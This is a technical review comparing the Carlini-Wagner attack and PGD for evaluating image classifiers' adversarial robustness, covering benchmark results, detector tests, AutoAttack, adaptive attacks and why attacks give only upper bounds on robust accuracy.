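A fair comparison of the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD needs the same networks, images, target classes and norm, and similar amounts of computation. It also needs a common measure, because the Carlini-Wagner attack returns a distance for each image, while PGD returns success or failure at one radius. Few experiments come close to meeting these conditions. Mądry and colleagues' "CW" rows don't count as a comparison of the two attacks, because they report results for PGD with margin loss.

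### The first comparison, in 2016

Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ attack with the iterated gradient sign method, which is PGD without a random start. They attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet and small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which had accuracies of 99.5% and 80% on ordinary images. They used 1,000 images from each dataset. For the iterated method, they searched for the smallest ε that reached the target class, so both attacks produced a distance for each image.

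| Dataset and target | Carlini-Wagner, mean L∞ | Iterated gradient sign, mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 |

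The Carlini-Wagner attack always succeeded. The iterated method missed 1% of the random targets on ImageNet and 2% of the least likely ones.

The Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller changes in seven of the nine rows and tied in one. In the remaining row, for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, its changes were 18% larger than the older method's, a difference of only about a third of an intensity level. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless write in their abstract that the new attacks are "never worse". Later in the paper, they describe their L∞ attack more modestly as "comparable in quality to prior work", with a higher success rate. This fairly describes the results with random targets, where the attack's advantage was 16% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10.

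The 40% advantage on ImageNet might have been smaller if the older method had used a smaller step. Its step size was 1/256, or about one intensity level, and the changes it had to find were only two or three levels. If ε is two steps, each pixel can take only five values during the attack, which leaves little room for refinement.

The two attacks also used different losses, and the Carlini-Wagner attack took about ten times as long. The paper doesn't report how many iterations the older method used. The results therefore can't show whether the Carlini-Wagner attack did better because of its margin loss, its way of limiting the perturbation or its longer running time.

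Iterating mattered much more than the choice between the two attacks. With random targets on ImageNet, the single-step fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of images, the iterated version on 99% and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100%.

### A transfer test on a robust network

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried both attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network without using its gradients. Sharma and Chen made the adversarial examples on three undefended networks with the same architecture, then checked how many also fooled the robust one. Success therefore required changes that carry over to a network not used to make them, which is a different task from a white-box attack.

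The experiment used 1,000 test images with a random target for each. PGD took 40 steps at each of ten radii from 0.1 to 1.0, and the reported radius was the smallest that gave its highest success rate. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack ran at several values of the confidence parameter κ. For each κ it tried nine values of c with 1,000 iterations each, a total of 9,000.

| Attack | Targeted success | L2 | L∞ | Untargeted success | L2 | L∞ |
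|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random start | 68.5% | 8.9 | 0.60 | 99.9% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| PGD, no random start | 75.1% | 7.4 | 0.92 | 99.8% | 10.7 | 0.90 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 2.5 | 0.55 | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 4.9 | 0.87 | 71.3% | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 8.0 | 0.99 | 99.1% | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 70 | 34.8% | 10.9 | 0.99 | 99.0% | 8.1 | 0.99 |

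PGD almost always caused some error, but it reached the chosen target on only 68.5% of images. When Sharma and Chen made the examples on a single undefended network, 99.7% caused some error and only 41.2% reached the target. A targeted example transfers only if the second network makes the same mistake as the first, whereas any mistake is enough for an untargeted one.

The untargeted figures are of little use for judging either attack, because the robust network had trained against changes of up to 0.3 and the best PGD radius here was 0.8. At 0.5, an attacker can already turn every image into the same grey. Sharma and Chen also tried to train the network against radii of 0.4 and above, but its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to about 11%. They defend allowing such large changes by arguing that L∞ is a poor measure of what people notice, since a change can be large in L∞ without making the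 image look very different from the original.

At κ = 30, the Carlini-Wagner attack matched PGD's targeted success with a smaller L2 distance (4.9 versus 8.9) but a larger L∞ distance (0.87 versus 0.60). Each attack made the smaller change in the norm it was designed for.

The Carlini-Wagner attack did best at κ = 50, with a clear lead in targeted success. At κ = 70 its success fell by more than half, probably because it often could not get the target that far ahead on all three source networks at once. With only one source network, raising κ from 50 to 70 increased targeted success from 51.5% to 75.8%. A good κ for transfer depends on the source networks, and an attacker would have no sure way to find it for an unknown network. The elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute changes, did better than both, with 98.5% at κ = 50.

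### Measuring each attack against a third one

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tested both attacks on six networks in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. They tuned the attacks unusually carefully, trying up to 96 settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack on each network, with five repetitions per image and 1,000 images. But they measured PGD's success at one L∞ radius and the Carlini-Wagner attack's median L2 distance, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

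Brendel and colleagues ran their own new attack under both norms, which gives the two attacks a common reference. The new attack starts from an image that the network already assigns to the target class and moves along the class boundary towards the original. The table gives their targeted results. The L∞ columns show the share of images that withstood the attack. In every column, a lower number means a stronger attack.

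| Network | PGD, L∞ | New attack, L∞ | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | New attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 65.6% | 56.0% | 4.79 | 1.70 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 46.4% | 39.8% | 4.06 | 2.31 |
| MNIST, distilled | 53.2% | 50.5% | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 39.7% | 37.6% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet, logit pairing | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 47.4% | 37.0% | 0.44 | 0.40 |

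Both standard attacks came close to the new one on the distilled network and the robust CIFAR-10 network. Both did much worse than it on the PGD-trained MNIST network, where the Carlini-Wagner attack needed almost three times the distance and PGD's success rate was nearly 10 percentage points lower than the new attack's. PGD also did poorly on the ordinary ImageNet network, where the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 10% worse than the reference.

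The tuning experiments showed that the Carlini-Wagner attack depends more on its settings than PGD does. A learning rate ten times too high or too low made its results almost 50% worse, and larger errors made it fail completely. PGD was less sensitive, though it also did much worse when the step size was very small. Using one setting for all six networks, instead of tuning for each, made the Carlini-Wagner attack's results a further 16% worse. An experiment that runs both attacks with default settings is therefore likely to favour PGD.

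*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared both attacks under the L2 norm. It measured robust accuracy under each attack at several radii, and how far that accuracy was above the lowest that any attack achieved. It reported both the average gap and the largest, since an attack that is good on average can still fail badly at one radius. The paper's own attack had the smallest average gap on two of three datasets and the smallest maximum gap on all three. PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool (an older minimum-norm method) sometimes made non-robust networks look robust.

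### One race car and one tiger

Melis and colleagues also compared PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on their race-car photograph under closely matched conditions. Each attack had 50 iterations to make a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet classify the photograph as "tiger".

Melis and colleagues fixed c at 0.4, with no outer search, and set κ to one million. No realistic lead between two logits comes near a million, so the margin loss never reached its floor. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore kept widening the target's lead, limited only by the distance term. The final perturbation had an L2 length of 1.87, and they used the same value as PGD's radius.

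Both attacks caused the image of the race car to be classified as a tiger. They used the same target, norm, perturbation size and number of iterations, which the larger experiments didn't manage. But these settings make the Carlini-Wagner attack behave much like a fixed-budget attack, so the test can't show which attack finds the smaller change. It could show which one produces higher confidence in the target class at a given perturbation size. Melis and colleagues plot the loss and the confidence over the 50 iterations, but they don't rank the attacks.

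Testing one image can show that the code works and that an adversarial example exists within a distance of 1.87 of this photograph. It isn't enough to estimate a success rate, because an attack that works on only half of all images would pass this test half the time.

### AttackBench

In AttackBench, the largest comparison, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks. The implementations came from six public libraries and from code that the attacks' inventors released.

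On CIFAR-10, they ran every program on all 10,000 test images and five networks: an undefended one, one with a certified defence, one whose defence obscures its gradients, and two with different kinds of adversarial training. That makes 510 experiments. On ImageNet, they used 5,000 images and four networks, three of them adversarially trained, and left out many programs that had done badly on CIFAR-10. This added 140 experiments. (The paper gives a total of 815, which doesn't match the 650 that these numbers add up to.)

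#### The budget and the goal

Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary iterations. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and stored the closest adversarial image the attack found. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack could finish without crashing but made no further progress.

Cinà and colleagues kept every program's default settings except those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most versions of that attack run 10,000 iterations for each value of c by default, so the researchers cut the iterations and the search over c to fit within the 2,000 passes. They divided PGD's passes among the ten radii in the search over ε, which left about 100 iterations for each radius.

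All the attacks were untargeted. AttackBench counts any error as a success, even for the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which aims at several classes in turn. The rankings therefore don't directly show which attack is better at reaching a class the attacker chose.

#### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by how close its distances come to the smallest ones that any of the programs found. Let dᵢ be the attack's distance on image i, dᵢ* the smallest known distance, and ε₀ the largest of these smallest distances. Cinà and colleagues define the score through areas under curves of robust accuracy, which comes to the same thing as

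optimality = Σ max(ε₀ − dᵢ, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − dᵢ*)

where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. A failure counts as an infinite distance and earns nothing. The global score is the average over all the networks.

Suppose the smallest known distances for three images are 1, 2 and 5. Then ε₀ is 5, and the best possible total is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. An attack that needs distances of 2 and 4 for the first two images and fails on the third totals 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and scores 4/7, or 57%. If the third image's smallest known distance were 50, the same attack would score 94/97, or 97%. One very hard image can raise all the scores and make a mediocre attack look almost optimal.

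*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that the score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. A new attack that finds smaller distances lowers the scores of the old ones, even though their results haven't changed.

#### PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack in the rankings

Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the two forms of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. The iterated gradient sign method followed at 94.6%, then ordinary PGD at about 93%. The Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst, at 62.5%.

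Under L2, DDN and Auto-PGD scored highest, at 92.9% each. Ordinary PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack were in neither the top five nor the bottom five, but the appendix lists their results for each network. Averaging those results over the five CIFAR-10 networks gives the following scores.

| Library | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | PGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | PGD, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 82% | 55% | 63% | 93% |
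| FoolBox | 79% | 80% | – | 91% |
| CleverHans | 78% | – | – | – |
| ART | 69% | 82% | 62% | 88% |
| TorchAttacks | 65% | 83% | – | 89% |
| DeepRobust | – | 59% | – | 89% |

Under L∞, every version of PGD beat both versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack by at least 25 points. Under L2, the best versions of the two attacks were nearly equal, at 83% and 82%. FoolBox's versions give the cleanest L2 comparison because both succeeded on more than 99% of images on every network. Of these two, the Carlini-Wagner attack did better on the undefended network (96% against 94%) and on one of the adversarially trained networks (94% against 86%), while PGD did better on the other three by 2 to 10 points.

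The poor L∞ ranking therefore doesn't apply to the L2 attack, which is what most people mean by the Carlini-Wagner attack. The L∞ version has to lower its threshold τ many times and also search for c, so 2,000 passes leave few for each round. In 2016, with many more passes, it slightly outperformed the iterated gradient sign method in most cases. Default settings may also have weakened both versions, since Brendel and colleagues found the attack sensitive to its settings.

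On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues publish only the five best attacks for each norm. DDN came first under L2, and the targeted version of Auto-PGD came first under L∞. The Carlini-Wagner attack is on neither list, so the benchmark's evidence on how it compares with PGD comes entirely from CIFAR-10.

#### Seconds that depend on the code

The ranking lists 2,314 seconds for the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack and 282 for PGD. This eightfold difference comes from the implementation rather than the algorithm. ART's implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack took 2,314 seconds on the more robust of the two adversarially trained networks. AdvLib's took 265 seconds on the same network, slightly less than AdvLib's PGD.

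(These are evidently times for one batch of 128 images. In a separate test with one image per batch, PGD took about 10 seconds.)

Under L2, the Carlini-Wagner attack was often faster than PGD. On the same network, FoolBox's Carlini-Wagner attack took 215 seconds and its PGD took 729. PGD took more than 760 seconds in both ART and TorchAttacks but only 274 in AdvLib, probably because AdvLib is the only one of these libraries that can search over ε for a whole batch at once.

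#### What differs between programs with the same name

Scores often varied more between libraries for the same attack than between attacks in the same library. AdvLib's PGD was the best of the five under L∞ and the worst under L2. The iterated gradient sign method scored 88% under L2 in FoolBox and 23% in ART.

Some of the variation in the Carlini-Wagner results comes from how many times each program updated the image. CleverHans used the full 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. ART's L2 version made about three backward passes for every forward one, so it used up its allowance after fewer than 500 forward passes. TorchAttacks stopped early. On the undefended network, it used about 200 iterations and scored 65%, while AdvLib used almost 1,000 and scored 96%. On one adversarially trained network, AdvLib's own L∞ version fooled the network on every image but scored only 0.6%. It used less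 than a third of its passes, so it seems to have stopped long before it had shrunk the perturbations.

On ImageNet, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The loss alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, because the two programs scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

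TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and a FoolBox program crashed while projecting under L0. Brendel and colleagues' attack came last or nearly last in AttackBench, although it had beaten both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack in their own experiments. On the undefended network under L2, it made 634 forward passes and no backward ones, so it apparently never found a starting image. In their own experiments, Brendel and colleagues had started it from real images of another class.

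A few of the lower scores also look wrong. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image on the undefended network, and its 5.2% success rate probably consists of images that the network already misclassified. Its optimality should be zero, but the appendix gives 66%. The network that obscures its gradients misclassified 34.5% of images without any attack. ART's L2 Carlini-Wagner program raised this only to 36.9%, yet its optimality score was 58%. For programs that often failed, the success rate is more reliable than the optimality score. The apparent errors mainly affect the ART and TorchAttacks rows for the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose true scores are probably lower than those in the table.

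*Adversarial Frontiers* builds on the benchmark but criticises it for testing each attack in isolation. The paper instead divides one total query budget among several attacks, which is closer to what a careful evaluator does. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench as a continuously updated leaderboard, so the published ranks may change as new attacks are added.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

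Many recent papers run both PGD and an attack labelled "C&W", but readers can compare the two in only a few of them. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the original Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with the same targets, norm and number of passes.

*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) tested both attacks on Inception v3 with 50 ImageNet photographs and the same limit of 250 iterations. It counted any misclassification as a success and restricted the attacks to a central region of the image.

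| Share of pixels the attack may change | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 84% | 82% |
| 25% | 36% | 72% |

Reddy and Gujral conclude that the Carlini-Wagner attack works better than PGD when only a small region of the image can be changed. But PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.02, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had no such limit, so only that attack could make up for having fewer pixels by changing each one more. The experiment mostly shows how much that limit weakens PGD. The rise from 82% to 88% amounts to three of the 50 images.

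The PGD results also don't fit the stated settings. The paper reports that the range between the largest and smallest pixel change grew by 289% when the region shrank to a quarter of the image. But with a step of 0.01, the first iteration already spreads the changes from −0.01 to 0.01, and the limit of 0.02 allows at most twice that range, an increase of 100%. Either the program didn't enforce the limit or the paper describes the settings incorrectly.

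*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) used the L2 norm for both attacks. PGD took 50 steps at each of five radii, which ranged from 3 to 11 on the MNIST tasks. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the paper used the number of binary-search steps as the measure of strength, varied it, and measured the size of the resulting perturbations. Raising the number of search steps is not equivalent to raising the radius, because a larger radius lets PGD change the image more, whereas more search steps give the Carlini-Wagner attack more chances to find a good c, which can make the perturbation smaller.

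*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports accuracy at a range of L∞ radii for PGD and the mean L2 distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which it runs with κ = 0 and a proper search over c. Using separate measures is a sound way to test a defence under two norms, but it can't show which attack is stronger.

Other papers have run PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, or margin loss, instead of the Carlini-Wagner attack itself. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which tests a defence for a model that links images and text, lists "C&W-10" next to ten-step PGD and describes it as an attack with a different loss surface, so it is probably ten steps of PGD with margin loss. All the paper's attacks are also run against the undefended model, without taking the defence into account. Cui and colleagues ran targeted attacks, with random and least likely targets, but only for PGD and four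 variants of the fast gradient sign method. Their "C&W" runs were untargeted and also used PGD with margin loss.

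## How a verdict about robustness depends on the attack

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can rank the same two models differently for four reasons. The attacks may measure different things or use different norms, in which case both results can be right. Alternatively, one attack may have missed adversarial examples, or a defence may exploit one attack's weaknesses, in which case at least one model looks more robust than it is.

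### Different measures

Suppose the smallest L2 changes that fool model A on four test images are 1, 1, 9 and 9, and those that fool model B are all 3. The mean distance is 5 for A and 3 for B, so A looks more robust. But at ε = 2, a perfect PGD attack fools A on half the images and B on none. At ε = 4, it still fools A on half the images but fools B on all four.

Drawing the same curve from both attacks tests for this cause. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the curve shows the share of images whose distance exceeds each ε. For PGD, it shows robust accuracy at the same radii and in the same norm. Cinà and colleagues point out that the median distance is the ε at which half the attacks succeed, so it gives one point on this curve. If the attacks produce similar curves and the two models' curves cross, the disagreement came from the choice of radius.

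Such crossings do occur. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* compares an ordinary image transformer with a variant that subtracts one attention map from another. The table shows PGD's success rates on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| L∞ radius | Differential attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23.6% | 18.7% |
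| 1/255 | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| 2/255 | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| 4/255 | 63.2% | 64.9% |

Differential attention is clearly the more fragile at small radii, but the order reverses slightly at 4/255.

The same paper reports results for the original Carlini-Wagner attack under L2. Among networks with differential attention, deeper ones required larger changes for the attack to succeed on every image. PGD and AutoAttack also fooled deeper versions less often at 1/255, but at 4/255 they succeeded almost every time, so depth no longer made a visible difference. Measuring distance can still distinguish models after success rates reach 100%, though the distance at which every attack succeeds depends entirely on the hardest image.

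Garcia-Duran and colleagues also ran a real Carlini-Wagner attack, and their ranking changed much more. Thirteen models have results for both attacks. Under L2 PGD, the motion-estimation network RAFT ranked first with six rounds of refinement and second with one. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, these two versions had the smallest distances and so ranked last. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.1, where 1 would mean identical orders. Without the three RAFT models that used the publicly released training, the correlation rises to about 0.7.

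This is again probably because the mean distance leaves out the runs in which RAFT mostly resisted the attack. The Carlini-Wagner success rates support this explanation because they fell as RAFT used more rounds, consistent with the overall trend under PGD. The main finding about the fly model held under both attacks. It was less robust than the two comparison networks, which had the same dynamics but lacked the fly's detailed wiring.

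### Different norms

A paper that runs Carlini-Wagner under L2 and PGD under L∞ changes the algorithm and the norm together. Running one algorithm under both norms, then both algorithms under one norm, separates the two effects. If the models' robustness ranking changes with the norm but not with the algorithm, the models resist different kinds of change.

Converting the distances afterwards doesn't solve the problem. For an image with n numbers,

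‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an L∞ size of 8/255 is compatible with any L2 length from 0.03 to 1.74.

When Garcia-Duran and colleagues ran PGD, the fly model ranked twelfth of 14 under the L2 norm and last under L∞. This change in rank is weak evidence of a real difference, because the fly model's L∞ score was almost the same as the next model's (0.569 against 0.571).

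### An attack that missed adversarial examples

Anyone can verify an adversarial example, so each attack can serve as a check on the other. Suppose both measure distance in L2 and attack the same image with the same target. If the Carlini-Wagner attack finds an example at a distance of 0.4 and PGD fails at ε = 0.5, PGD has missed an example inside its radius. If PGD succeeds at ε = 0.5 and the closest example the Carlini-Wagner attack finds is at 0.8, the Carlini-Wagner attack has missed a closer one.

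Attack results have to be compared image by image. Two attacks that each succeed on 60% of the images may not succeed on the same ones, in which case each has missed adversarial examples that the other found.

Examples made for another model can also show that an attack's search failed. Garcia-Duran and colleagues measured the accuracy of RAFT, run with twelve rounds of refinement, over a range of L∞ radii. Its average accuracy was 0.793 under PGD run on this network, but 0.741 under textures optimised for other models. An attacker who can read the network's parameters could use those textures too, so the PGD figure overstated the network's robustness.

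This matters for the claim that more rounds of refinement make RAFT more robust. Its average accuracy under PGD was 0.703 with six rounds. Using the lower figure for twelve rounds reduces the gap between six and twelve rounds from 0.09 to less than 0.04. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found no such benefit from refinement under transferred textures or a gradient-free attack. The extra rounds may mainly make the gradients harder to use.

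### A defence fitted to one attack

An attack with too few iterations will often do badly on undefended models as well as defended ones. If an attack works on an undefended model and fails only on the defended one, the defence may have removed the adversarial examples or merely disrupted that attack. A tester can find out which by changing the part of the attack that the defence may be disrupting, such as the loss, the starting point or the source of the gradient. If the changed attack succeeds, the defence was fitted to the original attack, whether or not its designers intended that.

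Cui and colleagues provide a mild example with AGFT, their method for training image-and-text models. They trained against two-step PGD, then tested with 20-step PGD using cross-entropy and with PGD using margin loss, which they label "C&W". Under the second attack, AGFT stayed first on average, but its lead over PMG-AFT, an earlier training method, fell from 4.9 points to 2.5. Among the four defences they attacked themselves, AGFT lost first place on three of the 15 datasets.

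| Dataset | AGFT, PGD | Best rival, PGD | AGFT, margin loss | Best rival, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 16.25% | 15.06% | 13.52% | 14.71% |
| Flowers102 | 35.95% | 33.36% | 30.69% | 30.92% |
| SUN397 | 36.39% | 32.21% | 30.73% | 31.11% |

Because both attacks used the same norm and radius, the loss is the most likely reason for the change. The radius can also change which method looks more robust. When models trained at 1/255 were attacked with cross-entropy PGD, AGFT led the rival method TGA-ZSR by 5.7 points at an attack radius of 1/255 but trailed it by 1.4 points at 4/255.

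When a study changes several things at once, it is harder to tell which one affected the result. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (Grezes, 2023) describes neurons whose output fades to zero for inputs far from a chosen centre. On MNIST, networks built from them were less confident than ordinary networks on images made with the fast gradient sign method. Grezes also found limitations under the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD, but on a speech-recognition task. Running all three attacks on both tasks would show whether the attack or the task exposed the weakness.

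### Why detectors need separate tests

A detector is meant to reject adversarial inputs rather than classify them correctly. The attacker succeeds only if the model outputs the target class t and the detector accepts the input. A fair test must also measure false alarms, because a detector could catch every attack by rejecting every input.

#### The traces that attacks leave

The earlier two-pixel linear example shows why a detector can catch one attack and miss the other. The leading class starts 5 logits ahead of the target, and this lead falls by 5 for each unit of L2 distance. If there are only two classes, the attacks end as follows.

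| Attack | Length of δ | Target's lead | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 5 | 2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| L2 PGD, ε = 3 | 3 | 10 | 99.995% |

A detector that rejects predictions below 90% confidence catches only the first. One that looks for noise in the pixels might catch only the PGD example, which has the largest perturbation. Raising the confidence parameter κ makes the prediction look more normal but adds more noise. With κ = 5, the Carlini-Wagner example might pass both detectors.

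L∞ PGD tends to change many pixels across a real image by the same maximum amount. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack can make larger changes where they help most and almost none elsewhere. A detector can also check whether the label stays the same after a small random change to the image. This may expose Carlini-Wagner examples made with κ = 0, but it would be less likely to expose PGD examples deep inside the target class.

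#### The ten detectors of 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attack ignored the detector. Using losses that took the detector into account, Carlini and Wagner could defeat all ten.

One detector flagged images with unusual weight on their minor principal components, which describe patterns that vary little across ordinary images. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and adversarial examples often changed them. The detector relied on this peculiarity of MNIST, so it didn't carry over to CIFAR-10.

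To attack detectors that were themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an extra class. If D is the detector's score, positive for a suspicious input, and M is the classifier's highest logit, the extra class receives the logit

(D + 1) · M

Suppose M is 10. A detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the combined network labels the input "adversarial". A score of −0.3 gives it a logit of 7, so the classifier's original label stands. The ordinary targeted attack can run on this combined network. Its margin loss pushes the target above every other class, including "adversarial", so one optimisation fools both the classifier and the detector.

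#### Detecting attacks from power use

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) detect adversarial inputs from a microcontroller's power use. They record the power while the network's last layer runs, filter out noise and measure how closely the trace matches one from an ordinary input of the predicted class. A statistical test then flags unusual matches. Across 318,400 ordinary and adversarial inputs, two microcontrollers and three networks, they report 40 missed attacks and no false alarms.

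Paul and Zuzak's tests included L∞ PGD with ε from 0.01 to 0.1 and a Carlini-Wagner objective with a distance term under L0, L2 and L∞. The accuracy figures combine all the attacks, so they don't show whether the detector handled one attack better than another. The margin loss had a floor of zero, and κ was never varied. They instead varied c from 0.1 to 1, which doesn't necessarily push a successful image further into the target class.

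Paul and Zuzak also tried an attacker who knows the detector's threshold and lowers ε or c until the detector stops flagging the input. In 500 runs of each attack, no input both fooled the network and escaped detection. But this attacker only weakens an ordinary attack and never optimises against the detector. They did not run a stronger test, which would add a term to the loss that makes the last layer's activations resemble those of real images from the target class.

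The paper's case also has two weaknesses. To show that attacks cause abnormal activity, it compares the last-layer activations of zeros altered to look like sixes with those of ordinary zeros, but ordinary sixes would also look abnormal by that measure. The printed statistical test is inconsistent with the reported absence of false alarms. With 100 ordinary traces per class, as in the paper's examples, the test would flag any match more than about half a standard deviation from the mean. If matches are normally distributed, that is about 64% of ordinary inputs. The program may have used a different formula from the printed one.

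### Taking the worst result for each input

Because robustness results depend on the attack, a simple response is to count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another succeeds on images 3 to 5. Each leaves an accuracy of 70%, but only five images survive both, so the combined accuracy is 50%. Averaging the two accuracies, or reporting the lower one, would still give 70%.

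AutoAttack makes this calculation by running four attacks in a fixed order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, targeted Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, targeted FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. Each attack runs only on images for which the earlier ones found no adversarial example. If Square Attack then finds many more adversarial examples, the defence has probably disrupted the gradients.

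Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case they found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 60.6% to 36.64% for the feature-scattering defence and from 32.32% to 0.28% for the defence that restricts the hidden space, but it fell by less than two points for Mądry and colleagues' network.

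A result labelled "AutoAttack" may not come from all four of its parts. Cui and colleagues ran only two versions of Auto-PGD, and AGFT scored 2.7 points higher than PMG-AFT. They left out the gradient-free search, which could have revealed whether the new training had disrupted the gradients.

AutoAttack also counts any wrong label as a success. To measure how often an attacker can reach a particular class t, the evaluator has to count only the attacked images that the model labels t, including when combining attacks. When measuring smallest distances, the evaluator combines attacks by keeping the shortest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image.

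### Diagnosing a failed run and adapting the attack

Combining attacks helps little if they all fail for the same reason. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) propose six automated checks. The table lists a likely problem and a possible fix for each warning sign.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Part of the model blocks it | Use another loss or a smooth substitute for that part |
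| Predictions change when the same input runs again | The defence is random | Average the gradient over several runs |
| The run found an adversarial image but returned another | The program kept only the last image | Return the best image found |
| The loss is still improving at the end | The run was too short or badly tuned | Add iterations or change the step size |
| The example fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack ignored part of the defence | Attack the complete system |
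| The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | The search is stuck | Change the loss or the starting point |

The last check works because a targeted attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the whole image with a real example of the target class. If an unlimited attack fails even though the model classifies at least one valid image as t, the failure must come from the search.

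These checks can identify a bad run, but they don't show how to attack an unfamiliar defence. The evaluator has to work out how the defence stops ordinary attacks and write a loss that avoids the obstacle, so the strength of the attack depends on how well they understand the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and broke thirteen published defences, even though the original papers already included attempts to adapt the attacks.

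Relying only on a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is. If designers try many versions of a defence against AutoAttack and publish the one with the highest accuracy, they favour versions on which its four searches fail. Some of these versions may have fewer adversarial examples, but others may only make them harder to find. Cinà and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, in which an attack does well on one model and poorly on others, and they average over several models to reduce that risk. A fixed set is still useful because everyone can run it the same way. It works best as a minimum test, followed by an attack written for that defence.

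### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so the robust accuracy it measures is at least as high as the true robust accuracy. If an image counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack, adding another attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

The distance an attack finds for a single image is likewise an upper bound. But the mean distance of successful attacks is not an upper bound on the mean for all images, because it leaves out the images on which the attack failed.

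Upper bounds on two models' robust accuracy can't prove which model is more robust. If attacks reduce model A's accuracy to 60% and model B's to 50%, a better attack might reduce A's to 40% and B's only to 45%. Proving that A is more robust requires a lower bound for A. Some verification methods provide one by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the model's label for certain images. If such a method proved that A labels at least 52% of the test images correctly under every allowed perturbation, A would be more robust than B on those images at that radius, and no later attack could reverse the ranking.
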